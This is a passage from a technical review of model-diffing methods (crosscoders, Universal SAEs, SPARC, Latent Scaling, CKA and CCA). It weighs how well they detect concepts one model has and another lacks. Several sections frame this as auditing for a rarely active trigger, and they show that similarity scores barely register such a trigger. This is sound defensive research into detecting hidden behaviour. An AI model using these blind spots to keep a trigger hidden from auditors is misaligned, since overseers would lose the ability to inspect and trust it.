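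Chaudhari and colleagues then trained a crosscoder in which each feature in a designated group had the same decoder vector in both models. Using cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, they counted 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the conventional model and 18,940 shared. The designated features had cosines near 1 only because the design forces their vectors to be equal.

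Forcing one vector onto two unrelated coordinate systems is questionable, and it may partly explain why penalty settings recommended for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions here. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the poor reconstructions to the greater divergence between the two models. The three counts depend on this design, so they are weak evidence about how many concepts the models share.

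Some of the other "shared" features had decoder vectors that pointed in almost opposite directions in the two models, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in so many dimensions. This may be because these features work together with the designated features. Suppose a designated feature adds a vector d to both models, and another feature, active at the same strength, adds d to A and −d to B. Together they add 2d to A and nothing to B, so two features that each look shared would represent something that only A has.

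### Training features to match

Some joint dictionaries are trained in a way that encourages more agreement between models than a crosscoder's training does. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) picks one model at random at each training step, encodes its activations with that model's own encoder, and uses the resulting code to reconstruct every model's activations. Each encoder therefore has to produce a code that works for all the models without input from the other encoders.

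This removes the ambiguity of a summed code, but it further reduces the benefit of representing exclusive concepts. Take two models and a concept of variance 1. If both models have the concept, a feature for it lowers the total squared error by 2 at every step. If only A has it, the feature lowers the error by 1, and only on the half of the steps that start from A. On average, the shared feature therefore lowers the error four times as much as the exclusive one, compared with twice as much in a crosscoder. With three models, it lowers the error nine times as much. Thasarathan and colleagues note that their training favours concepts that all the models represent well.

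"Universal Sparse Autoencoders" compares a dictionary trained jointly on DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT with sparse autoencoders trained on each model alone. Only 23 to 38 percent of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The paper suggests that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. However, much of the mismatch could come from the ordinary variation between training runs that Paulo and Belrose measured.

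Whether a feature looks universal also depends on the measure. Thasarathan and colleagues calculate a firing entropy, which is highest when a feature is active equally often in every model. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features had the maximum entropy. But the entropy compares only how often a feature is active, so it would be just as high if the feature responded to different images in each model. A stricter measure is the share of a feature's activations in one model that coincide with activations in both others. This was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP.

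Some features are still exclusive to one model after this training. Thasarathan and colleagues found features active only in DINOv2 that responded to converging perspective lines and tilted scenes. But Dhimoila and colleagues point out that a Universal SAE can get stuck with one concept in two slots, with each model's encoder using a different slot. A feature that is active in only one model could therefore be one of two copies of a shared concept.

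*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) enforces agreement more directly. It adds up the models' scores for each slot, keeps the k slots with the highest totals, and switches off the rest in every model. Each model keeps its own values in those k slots. A second term in the training loss penalises errors in reconstructing one model's activations from another's code.

The method was tested on DINO and on the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Agreement was measured as the overlap between the labels of the 50 inputs that most strongly activated a slot in each model. The average overlap was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 when slots were selected separately for each model and 0.22 for a Universal SAE.

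The overlap is evidence that the slots line up, at least for concepts that have labels. In SPARC, no slot was active in some of the models and dead in the others, whereas about half of the Universal SAE's slots were. This can't show that the models have all their concepts in common, because SPARC chooses the same slots for every model. If a concept scores 10 in one model and 0 in the other, it ranks above a concept that scores 4 in each, and its slot is selected for both models. Forcing the same choice on every model also generally made SPARC less accurate at reconstructing each model from its own code than the version with separate choices, at the same dictionary size and sparsity.

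### When does merging two directions lower the loss?

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) work out when a dictionary merges two directions into one. They study models like CLIP, which place images and text in a common space, so cosine is a meaningful way to compare their directions. Across 65 kinds of object, the image direction and the text direction for the same object had an average cosine of about 0.49. A dictionary that gives each concept one direction for both images and text can't represent both directions exactly.

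If there are enough slots, the reconstruction loss is lowest when the two directions have separate ones. Otherwise, some directions have to share a slot. Which directions share depends mainly on the angle between them, so two different concepts whose directions happen to be close may merge while the two versions of one concept stay separate.

Researchers often add a term to the loss that rewards image and text codes for using the same slots. Lee and colleagues calculate how much weight this term needs before merging pays. Let the two directions have cosine ρ, and let z be the concept's strength, the same in the image and its caption. If the directions have separate slots, both reconstructions are perfect and the reward is zero. If they share one slot, the best direction lies midway between them. Each reconstruction then loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of z², so the total cost is (1 − ρ)z². The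 reward is the product of the two strengths in the slot, (1 + ρ)z²/2, multiplied by its weight λ. Merging lowers the loss when

λ > 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67 and merging loses 25 percent of the concept's variance. At ρ = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.11 and the loss to 5 percent.

This calculation requires only that the strengths of the two directions rise and fall together, not that the directions have the same meaning. Two different concepts that always occur together would therefore merge at the same threshold. A crosscoder has no such threshold, because its training loss does not penalize a difference in direction between a feature's two decoder vectors. Training favors separate features for the two concepts only when some inputs contain one concept without the other.

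Lee and colleagues avoid the trade-off by training one dictionary on images and another on text, then pairing the features whose strengths correlate best. The reconstructions stayed accurate, and the correct caption ranked first for 16.0 percent of images, compared with 7.1 percent for the best joint method. But if the two dictionaries have the same number of active features, every one of them gets a partner. Model diffing would also need a minimum correlation below which features stay unmatched. Otherwise, a concept that only one model has would still be paired with a feature from the other.

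## When do these dictionaries report differences that are not there?

A crosscoder can also report a false difference by giving one model an exclusive feature for a concept both models have. This happens often when training uses the sparsity penalty. Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat model were for concepts the base model also represents. They trace these errors to two effects of the penalty, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

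### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage can occur when both models have a concept but one represents it more weakly. The penalty applies separately to what a feature adds to each model's reconstruction, so training can remove the feature's weaker contribution and keep the stronger one.

Suppose that a concept, whenever it is on, has strength 1 in the chat model and strength s in the base model. A feature for it adds x to the chat reconstruction and y to the base reconstruction, and contributes this much to the loss:

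(1 − x)² + (s − y)² + λ(x + y)

The loss is lowest at x = 1 − λ/2 and y = s − λ/2, or y = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.6, this gives:

| Strength in the base model | Added to chat | Added to base | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the feature looks fully exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the same concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength. That quarter ends up in the base model's reconstruction error, and a larger dictionary wouldn't fix this.

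Shrinkage also makes the split between shared and exclusive features look cleaner than it is. Minder and colleagues found three clear groups of decoder norms in Gemma and concluded that the loss had produced them. The Claude 3 Sonnet comparison found the same three groups, so they may not be evidence that "shared" and "exclusive" are natural categories.

### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, a crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two models. Suppose both models have a concept at strength 1. A shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 adds a penalty of 2λ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature together give the same reconstructions and add a penalty of λ each, so the loss is the same.

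If the two models always use the concept on the same inputs, splitting it into one feature per model takes up an extra slot, which is some reason not to split it when the dictionary is crowded. If the models use it on partly different inputs, splitting can save a slot instead. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, both models use the concept on 60, only the chat model uses it on 20, and only the base model uses it on the other 20. A crosscoder could represent this with three features, one for each case. It could also use just two, one that is active whenever the chat model uses the concept and one that is active whenever the base model does.

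| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary slots | 3 | 2 |
| Total penalty | 160λ | 160λ |
| Total number of activations | 100 | 160 |

The two-feature version has the same loss and frees a slot. But its "chat-only" feature is active on 80 inputs, and the base model also has the concept on 60 of them. So the same shortage of slots that makes a crosscoder leave out concepts only one model has can also make it report differences that are not there.

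BatchTopK limits the number of activations instead of penalising their size, so it favours the three-feature version if the limit leaves room for another activation. It also does not penalise the length of a decoder vector, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. Kassem and colleagues cite both artefacts as their reason for using BatchTopK.

### How Latent Scaling detects the two artefacts

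Minder and colleagues test exclusive features with a method they call Latent Scaling. Take a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model, with strength fᵢ on input i and a chat decoder vector d of length 1. Let hᵢ be the base model's activation on the same input. The method finds the number β that makes βfᵢd the best fit to hᵢ, by minimising the sum of ‖βfᵢd − hᵢ‖² over many inputs. The solution is

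β = Σᵢ fᵢ(hᵢ · d) / Σᵢ fᵢ²

If the feature is always either 0 or 1, and the concept has strength α in the base model whenever it is present there, then β is α times the share of the feature's active inputs on which the base model has the concept. A second fit gives β for the chat model's activations, and the test uses the ratio of the two:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The base model's β alone would not be enough because, with superposition, even a concept that only the chat model has may lie along a direction that overlaps with other things in the base model.

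The ratio is 0.25 in the shrinkage example and 60/80, or 0.75, in the decoupling example. To find out which artefact is responsible, Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation and on the error that remains when the reconstruction leaves out the feature being tested. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the base model's error because no feature reconstructs it there. After decoupling, it is in the base model's reconstruction because other features supply it.

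| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chat model has the concept | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage (base strength 0.25) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling (60 of 80 inputs) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary shared feature | 1 | 1 |

These are idealised values. In practice, the penalty also weakens the base model's own feature in the decoupling case, which would leave some of the concept in the error. Minder and colleagues count a feature as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

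The test measures the chat model's direction in the base model, so it can miss a concept whose direction has changed. If the base model represents the concept at full strength but in a direction 80 degrees away, the ratio is about 0.17. Barez and colleagues warn that features can drift this way during training and cause false positives in model diffing. Using Latent Scaling on two separately trained models would first require fitting a map between their coordinates.

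### What the test found in Gemma and other models

Minder and colleagues compared two Gemma crosscoders of the same size and about the same sparsity, one trained with the penalty and the other with BatchTopK. They counted a feature as exclusive to the chat model if its base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector (a relative decoder norm of about 0.83 or higher).

Training with the penalty produced 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the two thresholds. BatchTopK produced only 134 such features, and nearly all passed. The decoder norm also became a good guide to how specific a BatchTopK feature was, correlating at 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio.

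They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, this time counting an exclusive feature as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Penalty: exclusive features | False | BatchTopK: exclusive features | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
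| Meditron3-Gemma (medicine) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron-Qwen 1.5B (reasoning) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In the last two rows, BatchTopK produced no false differences because it labelled no features as exclusive. Latent Scaling found 13 features with ratios below 0.2 in the medical BatchTopK crosscoder, so there were probably some real differences that the decoder norm did not reveal. Both models in these rows were made by further training an already fine-tuned model on a narrower subject, which is a common situation in an audit.

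The crosscoder trained with the penalty contained real differences, but its decoder norms were a poor guide to them. One of its features is active when the chat model needs to reinterpret or clarify a request. This feature had the 54th-lowest error ratio of the 3,176 exclusive features but ranked 3,143rd by decoder norm, so an auditor who started with the most exclusive-looking features would reach it almost last. The features that the two artefacts affected most were also the hardest to interpret in tests where a language model described each feature and then used the description to pick out texts that activate it.

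### Do the exclusive features explain how the models differ?

A feature can be specific to the chat model without having much effect on what that model writes. To measure this effect across 512 conversations, Minder and colleagues took the base model's middle-layer activations, added what a chosen set of features contributes to the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. As a baseline, they measured the KL divergence when they inserted the base model's activations unchanged.

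Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 59 percent of the gap between the two models over full responses, and 78 percent over tokens 2 through 10. The two crosscoders did almost equally well. The early tokens matter because the gap is largest there, more than three times the average over the full response.

Decoder norm picked out the important features in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the one trained with the penalty. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that decoder norm ranked as most specific to the chat model and split them in half by rank. The top half closed 50 percent of the early gap, and the bottom half closed 6 percent. In the crosscoder trained with the penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked that crosscoder's features by Latent Scaling instead, its top half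 did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

This is good evidence that decoder norm ranks features usefully under BatchTopK. It is weaker evidence for the "exclusive" label, because only 134 of the 1,588 features in the top half count as exclusive. Much of the effect may also come from a few positions in the text. Using the chat model's activations only at the chat formatting tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, closed the gap at least as well as the half of the features most specific to the chat model.

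The test also showed how much the dictionary leaves out. Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction and added only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activation that no feature describes. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the whole dictionary did. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, put both figures at about 60 percent, so the portions they close must overlap. Over the first nine tokens, the error did much worse than the dictionary, which suggests that the features capture how the chat model begins a response better than how it continues. An auditor who checked every feature could still miss differences that matter to the model's behaviour.

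### Mirrored features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to the base model and to the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning mostly added new concepts, the fine-tuned model should have many more. Where they could interpret the features, the two sets also tended to respond to the same kinds of text, such as text about chatbot behaviour.

They first suspected their crosscoder's training data, because it included many chat transcripts. Removing the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20 percent but left them just as evenly split between the two models.

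Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes when a model uses a concept it already has. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also responds to the request that leads to the refusal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations by giving two simulated models the same concepts and varying how often each concept was active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive features, in equal numbers for each model. The researchers think this explains at least part of the symmetry, but don't consider the question settled.

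In the Gemma crosscoder trained with the penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 percent of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts, and some almost never overlapped. In those pairs the models do differ in when the features are active, but an auditor who takes "chat-only" to mean "a new concept" will misunderstand the difference. These pairs account for only a small part of the more than 2,000 false differences. In other cases the base model's version of the concept may be spread over several features, or shrinkage may have removed it.

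Aranguri, in *Tied Crosscoder*, proposes a design that lets the models use one concept at different times. Each concept still has one decoder vector per model, but it has three strengths instead of one:

contribution to base = (f_shared + f_base) × d_base

contribution to chat = (f_shared + f_chat) × d_chat

In the earlier example, the shared strength would be active on the 60 inputs where both models have the concept, and each of the other strengths would be active on 20 inputs. This crosscoder would show one concept that the models use somewhat differently, whereas a standard crosscoder could show two unrelated exclusive features.

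A small experiment with a planted difference supports the idea behind this design. One copy of Gemma 2 2B learned to complete sentences with the correct colour, blue or green, and another learned to give the other colour half the time. Both copies had both concepts, but a standard crosscoder produced an exclusive feature for each copy. Both features promoted the words "blue" and "green", and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

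Aranguri trained a tied crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma. One concept was active in the chat model when the assistant refused a request, and in the base model on refusals in ordinary web text. Another concept related to refusals was active in the base model on legal and medical disclaimers. This suggests that chat training put existing concepts to new uses, although the examples were chosen by hand.

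If training penalised all three strengths equally, the loss would again be the same whether the crosscoder used the shared strength or the two separate ones. Training therefore has to favour the shared strength, but favouring it too strongly can combine different concepts into one, which is a false match. Aranguri tried only one setting. In that run, any concept with an active chat strength had a shared strength that was active even more often, so no concept looked entirely new in the chat model. A weaker preference for sharing might have led to a different result.

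### Why a count of exclusive features says little

Repeated comparisons of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B show how much the number of reported differences depends on the method. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained the smaller crosscoder that Minder and colleagues later re-examined.

| Crosscoder | Who counted | Chat-exclusive | Base-exclusive |
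|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features, penalty | Kissane and colleagues | about 225 | about 60 |
| The same crosscoder | Minder and colleagues | 265 | 98 |
| 73,728 features, penalty | Minder and colleagues | 3,176 | 1,437 |
| 73,728 features, BatchTopK | Minder and colleagues | 134 | 5 |

The first two rows describe the same trained crosscoder and probably differ because the two teams used different cut-offs. Across the table, the number of chat-exclusive features varies by a factor of more than 20, and the ratio of chat-exclusive to base-exclusive features ranges from about 2 to 27. Shi and colleagues point out that the features that look exclusive depend on the crosscoder's training objective as well as on the models.

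The number of features that the decoder norm labels chat-exclusive can move in the opposite direction from the number of real differences. Switching from the penalty to BatchTopK cut the number of chat-exclusive features from 3,176 to 134, while the number with Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2 rose from 13 to 301. Because the decoder norm labeled only 134 features chat-exclusive in total, it must have missed more than half of the 301 that this test identifies as most specific to the chat model.

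BatchTopK removes most of the false differences but still misses some real ones, because it is still biased towards shared features. Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat model alone, applied Latent Scaling to its features, and found many more chat-specific features than the BatchTopK crosscoder had. Minder and colleagues tried ranking the features separately for each model, but this didn't help them find more, because the extra "exclusive" features were more affected by latent decoupling.

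False differences and missed differences can also cancel out in the total. In the earlier example with 100 concepts, the method reported 12 differences, close to the true count of 10, but six of them were false and it missed four real ones.

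## Why can a similarity score be near 1 when one model has an extra concept?

Averaging can keep a similarity score near 1 even when one model has an extra concept. Some scores weight each concept by its variance, so a rare or faint concept barely affects the result. Others compare only as many directions as the smaller representation has and leave out the rest. A shortage of dictionary slots can't be the cause, because these scores don't use a dictionary.

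### Four common scores

All four start from two activation matrices, X for model A and Y for model B, with one row per input and each column shifted to have mean zero.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a direction in each model such that activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues until the smaller representation has no directions left. If that representation has p dimensions, the score is the mean of the p correlations:

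CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Some researchers average the squared correlations instead. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a direction with tiny variance counts as much as one with large variance.

Much of that tiny variance may be noise, so *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a truncated form of CCA. The method first finds each model's principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, each at right angles to the ones before. It keeps enough of them to explain a set share of the variance, usually 99 percent according to Klabunde and colleagues, and applies CCA to the components it kept.

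*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, researchers build a table S of how similar every pair of inputs is, then correlate the two tables:

RSA = correlation(Sᴬ, Sᴮ)

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also compares two tables of similarities, using dot products:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every column of X and every column of Y, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) note in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that RSA based on distances between inputs becomes equivalent to CKA after an extra centring step.

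CKA became popular because of a test in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019). They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer of another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3 percent of the time when they measured similarity with CKA, and between 1.4 and 15.1 percent of the time with the CCA-based scores. CKA is therefore a reasonable way to decide which layers of two models to compare, but the test didn't measure whether CKA can detect something that only one of the layers contains.

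### What one concept adds to the score

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA is a sum over pairs of principal components:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of A's component i, μⱼ is the variance of B's component j, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two across inputs. Each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two variances. If a component has a tenth of the usual variance in both models, a perfect match on it adds only a hundredth as much as a perfect match on an ordinary one. The mean squared version of CCA is the same sum without the variances, divided by p.

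In the toy pair, each of the nine shared concepts has variance 1 in both models and correlates perfectly with its counterpart, so the numerator is 9. The tenth concept has no counterpart in B, so it appears only in the denominator:

CKA = 9 / (3√(9 + v²))

For small v, this score is about 1 − v²/18. CCA gives exactly 1 for any v, because each of B's nine dimensions has a perfect match in A. This holds even at v = 1,000, when the tenth concept accounts for 99 percent of A's variance.

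Two other measures do somewhat better. The *orthogonal Procrustes distance* scales both sets of activations to the same total size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the squared differences that remain. It ranges from 0, a perfect fit, to 2. Linear regression measures how much of the variance in one model's activations a linear map can predict from the other's.

| Variance of the tenth concept | CKA | CCA | Procrustes distance | A's variance predicted from B |
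|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.103 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.011 | 98.9% |
| 0.001 (the rare trigger) | 1.000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

For a small variance v, the Procrustes distance is roughly v/9, so it shrinks in proportion to v, while CKA's shortfall from 1 shrinks in proportion to v². Regression has the further advantage that researchers can run it in both directions. In the toy pair, A predicts all of B but B predicts only part of A, which shows that A has the extra concept. With real models, neither fully predicts the other, so the difference between the two directions is harder to interpret.

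The CCA score of 1 depends on how the mean is calculated. Dividing by A's ten dimensions and counting the unmatched one as zero would give 0.9. But this change helps little in a large model, where one unmatched direction among 4,096 lowers the mean by at most about 0.0002. SVCCA can also discard the tenth concept before comparing the models. This happens if v is below about 0.09, because the nine shared concepts then explain 99 percent of A's variance.

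CKA can also be near 1 when the extra concepts have as much variance as the shared ones. If A had 1,010 concepts with equal variance and B had only 1,000 of them, CKA would be 0.995, even though B lacked ten of A's concepts.

### The same effect in trained networks

Kornblith and colleagues found that two copies of an image network agreed on the components with the largest variance and much less on the rest. In the next-to-last layer, which has 64 units, the copies shared only about ten dimensions, which is the number of categories the network had learned to recognise. So two models can have a high CKA score even when many directions in one have no close counterpart in the other, although some of those directions may be noise.

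In a different experiment, described in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) applied linear maps to the activations of a CLIP image model to make them better match human judgements of which pictures are alike. One map could rearrange the space freely, while another had to preserve each picture's close neighbours. Measured by CKA, the neighbour-preserving version was more similar to the freely rearranged version than to the original. The result was much the same when the researchers kept only the ten largest components, but on the remaining 758, the neighbour-preserving version was closer to the original.

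The smaller components mattered for classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained classifiers on five examples per category and averaged the accuracy over several tasks. The neighbour-preserving version reached 70 percent, close to the original's 68 percent. The freely rearranged version, which CKA had rated as more similar to the original, reached 48 percent.

### Do the scores track behaviour?

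In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity scores respond to changes that matter. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each step they trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and scored how similar the reduced layer was to the original. They called a change detectable once the score showed a bigger difference between the reduced and original layers than between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

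| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations, was the most sensitive of the measures compared, but also the most affected by random variation. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT copies differed more from each other than the seventh layer did from any other layer in its own copy. An auditor who relied on it would find many false differences.

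Ding and colleagues then tested how well each measure predicts differences in behaviour. They ranked a collection of models twice, once by how much each model's activations differed from the best performer's and once by how much worse it performed. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
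| Layer and seed | Film-review probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Components deleted and seed | Film-review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Reasoning about numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The correlations are high when the models differ in ways that affect most inputs. They are much lower in the last three rows, where the models perform similarly on ordinary text but differ on unusual text. Ding and colleagues computed the activations for those rows on ordinary text, so the correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 in the third row are fairly impressive. The last two rows are closer to what an auditor faces when looking for a behaviour that normal inputs don't reveal, and no measure was much use in those rows.

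A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), uses two kinds of test. One correlates similarity scores with differences in the models' individual predictions. The other checks whether the scores separate groups of models designed to be similar within a group and different between groups. The group test could address the missed-concept problem if all the models in one group had a planted concept and the others did not. But the test is relative, so a similarity measure can pass by scoring pairs within a group at 0.999 and pairs from different groups at 0.998. An auditor still would not know whether 0.998 is low enough to worry about.

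*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) summarises work by Davari and colleagues, who showed that shifting the activations of a subset of inputs can change CKA a great deal. They could also deliberately raise or lower the score without changing a network's behaviour.

CKA depends on how much the activations vary, regardless of how that variation affects the output. Suppose A and B have the same nine concepts, but 1 percent of A's activations are also shifted a distance of 20 along a new direction. That direction has a variance of about 4, and CKA drops to 0.60, even if later layers ignore the direction and A behaves as before. A trigger that is active at strength 1 on the same 1 percent of inputs would lower CKA by less than 0.00001, however much it changed the output.

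### How the sample distorts the score

With too few inputs, CCA can give unrelated models a perfect score. If each representation has at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs, a linear map can turn either one into the other exactly. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score that, like CCA's, is unaffected by linear maps gives all such representations the same result. An auditor comparing two models with 4,096-dimensional activations on 4,000 texts would learn nothing from such a score.

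The standard CKA estimate also rises when inputs are scarce. For two matrices of unrelated random numbers, with N inputs and P columns each, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues cite reduces to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 4,096 columns, this gives 0.80 for 1,000 inputs, 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. Real activations have their variance concentrated in fewer directions, so their scores are probably inflated less. Most of the inflation comes from comparing each input with itself, and a "debiased" version of CKA removes those comparisons. Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the pairing of inputs and recomputing the score. In a comparison of brain recordings with image networks, shuffling hardly changed the standard score, so most of the apparent similarity did not come from how the two systems responded to particular images. The debiased score fell to zero after shuffling,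 as it should.

The number of inputs needed depends on the score. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA gave stable scores with 10,000 images, but a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. These figures are for broad comparisons of vision models. A concept that is active on one input in 100,000 would probably not occur in a sample of 10,000.

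Measuring too few neurons causes the opposite error, making the debiased estimate too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the error depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively fill. If two identical representations fill 300 dimensions evenly and researchers record 200 neurons from each, the paper's formula predicts a score of 0.40 instead of 1. The problem mainly affects neuroscientists, since someone with full access to an AI model can record every neuron. Kang and colleagues trace the error to the principal components, which mix together as researchers record fewer neurons. The smallest components mix first, and a faint concept would be in those.

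Even with unlimited data, CKA can also be low because two models represent the same concepts at different strengths. Suppose both models have the same nine concepts, but B represents one of them ten times as strongly as A does. A linear map recovers either model's activations exactly from the other's, so CCA is 1, but CKA is 0.36. *Contravariance Theory* calls two networks weakly aligned when such a map exists, and strongly aligned when their individual neurons also match. It proves that for networks solving the same sufficiently hard task, weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment of the neurons that the task uses.

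The paper concludes that the choice of similarity measure matters little for hard tasks, but that conclusion doesn't safely extend to CKA. For networks with ReLU neurons, the theorem allows each matched neuron to have its own scale, and unequal scales are enough to lower CKA. The theorem also covers only what the shared task requires, so we can learn little from it about private concepts.

Architecture can also affect the scores. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks trained on the same simple tasks, and both SVCCA and CKA grouped them by architecture. A low score between a mixture-of-experts model and a conventional one might therefore reflect differences in architecture more than differences in concepts.

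### Do models converge on one representation?

If all good models ended up with the same representation, there would be little left for model diffing to find. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis: as models improve, their representations become more alike, even across architectures and between images and text. Their main evidence came from nearest neighbours. For each input i, they took the k inputs with the most similar activations in each model and measured the overlap:

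overlap(i) = (number of neighbours in common) / k

Average overlap rose as models got better. Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA.

Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that the trend with CKA and some other scores is a side effect of model size. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) reports that wider models score higher even when their activations are random, and that the trend disappears after a correction for width and depth. Only agreement about close neighbours remains. Bangachev and colleagues are not sure the width effect is entirely an artefact. They found that dictionary features overlap less in wider models, and they argue that less interference between features would make the models' representations more alike.

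Koepke and colleagues (2026) challenged the neighbour evidence too. They found that the overlap falls substantially on larger samples, and concluded that representations do not converge on a single model of reality. A plausible reason for the fall is that larger samples require finer distinctions. Among a thousand pictures, a dog's nearest neighbours may be the other dogs, but among a million they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. Two models that both group dogs together can still differ in which other features make two dogs similar.

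If Huh and colleagues are right, good models share most of the structure near a typical input. If Gröger and colleagues are right, a rising CKA between larger models is no evidence that their differences are shrinking. Koepke's results suggest that many differences are in fine detail. But even under the strongest form of convergence, one model could still have a concept that the other lacks, because the overlap is an average over inputs. If a concept is active on one input in a thousand and completely changes those inputs' neighbours, the average falls by only about 0.001.

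Models also agree least on rare material. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found that alignment was higher for more frequent words. They attribute this to noise, since a model learns less precisely about things it has seldom seen. An auditor could restrict the comparison to rare inputs so that common concepts don't hide a rare one, but disagreement on those inputs may come from sparse training data instead of a concept that one model lacks.

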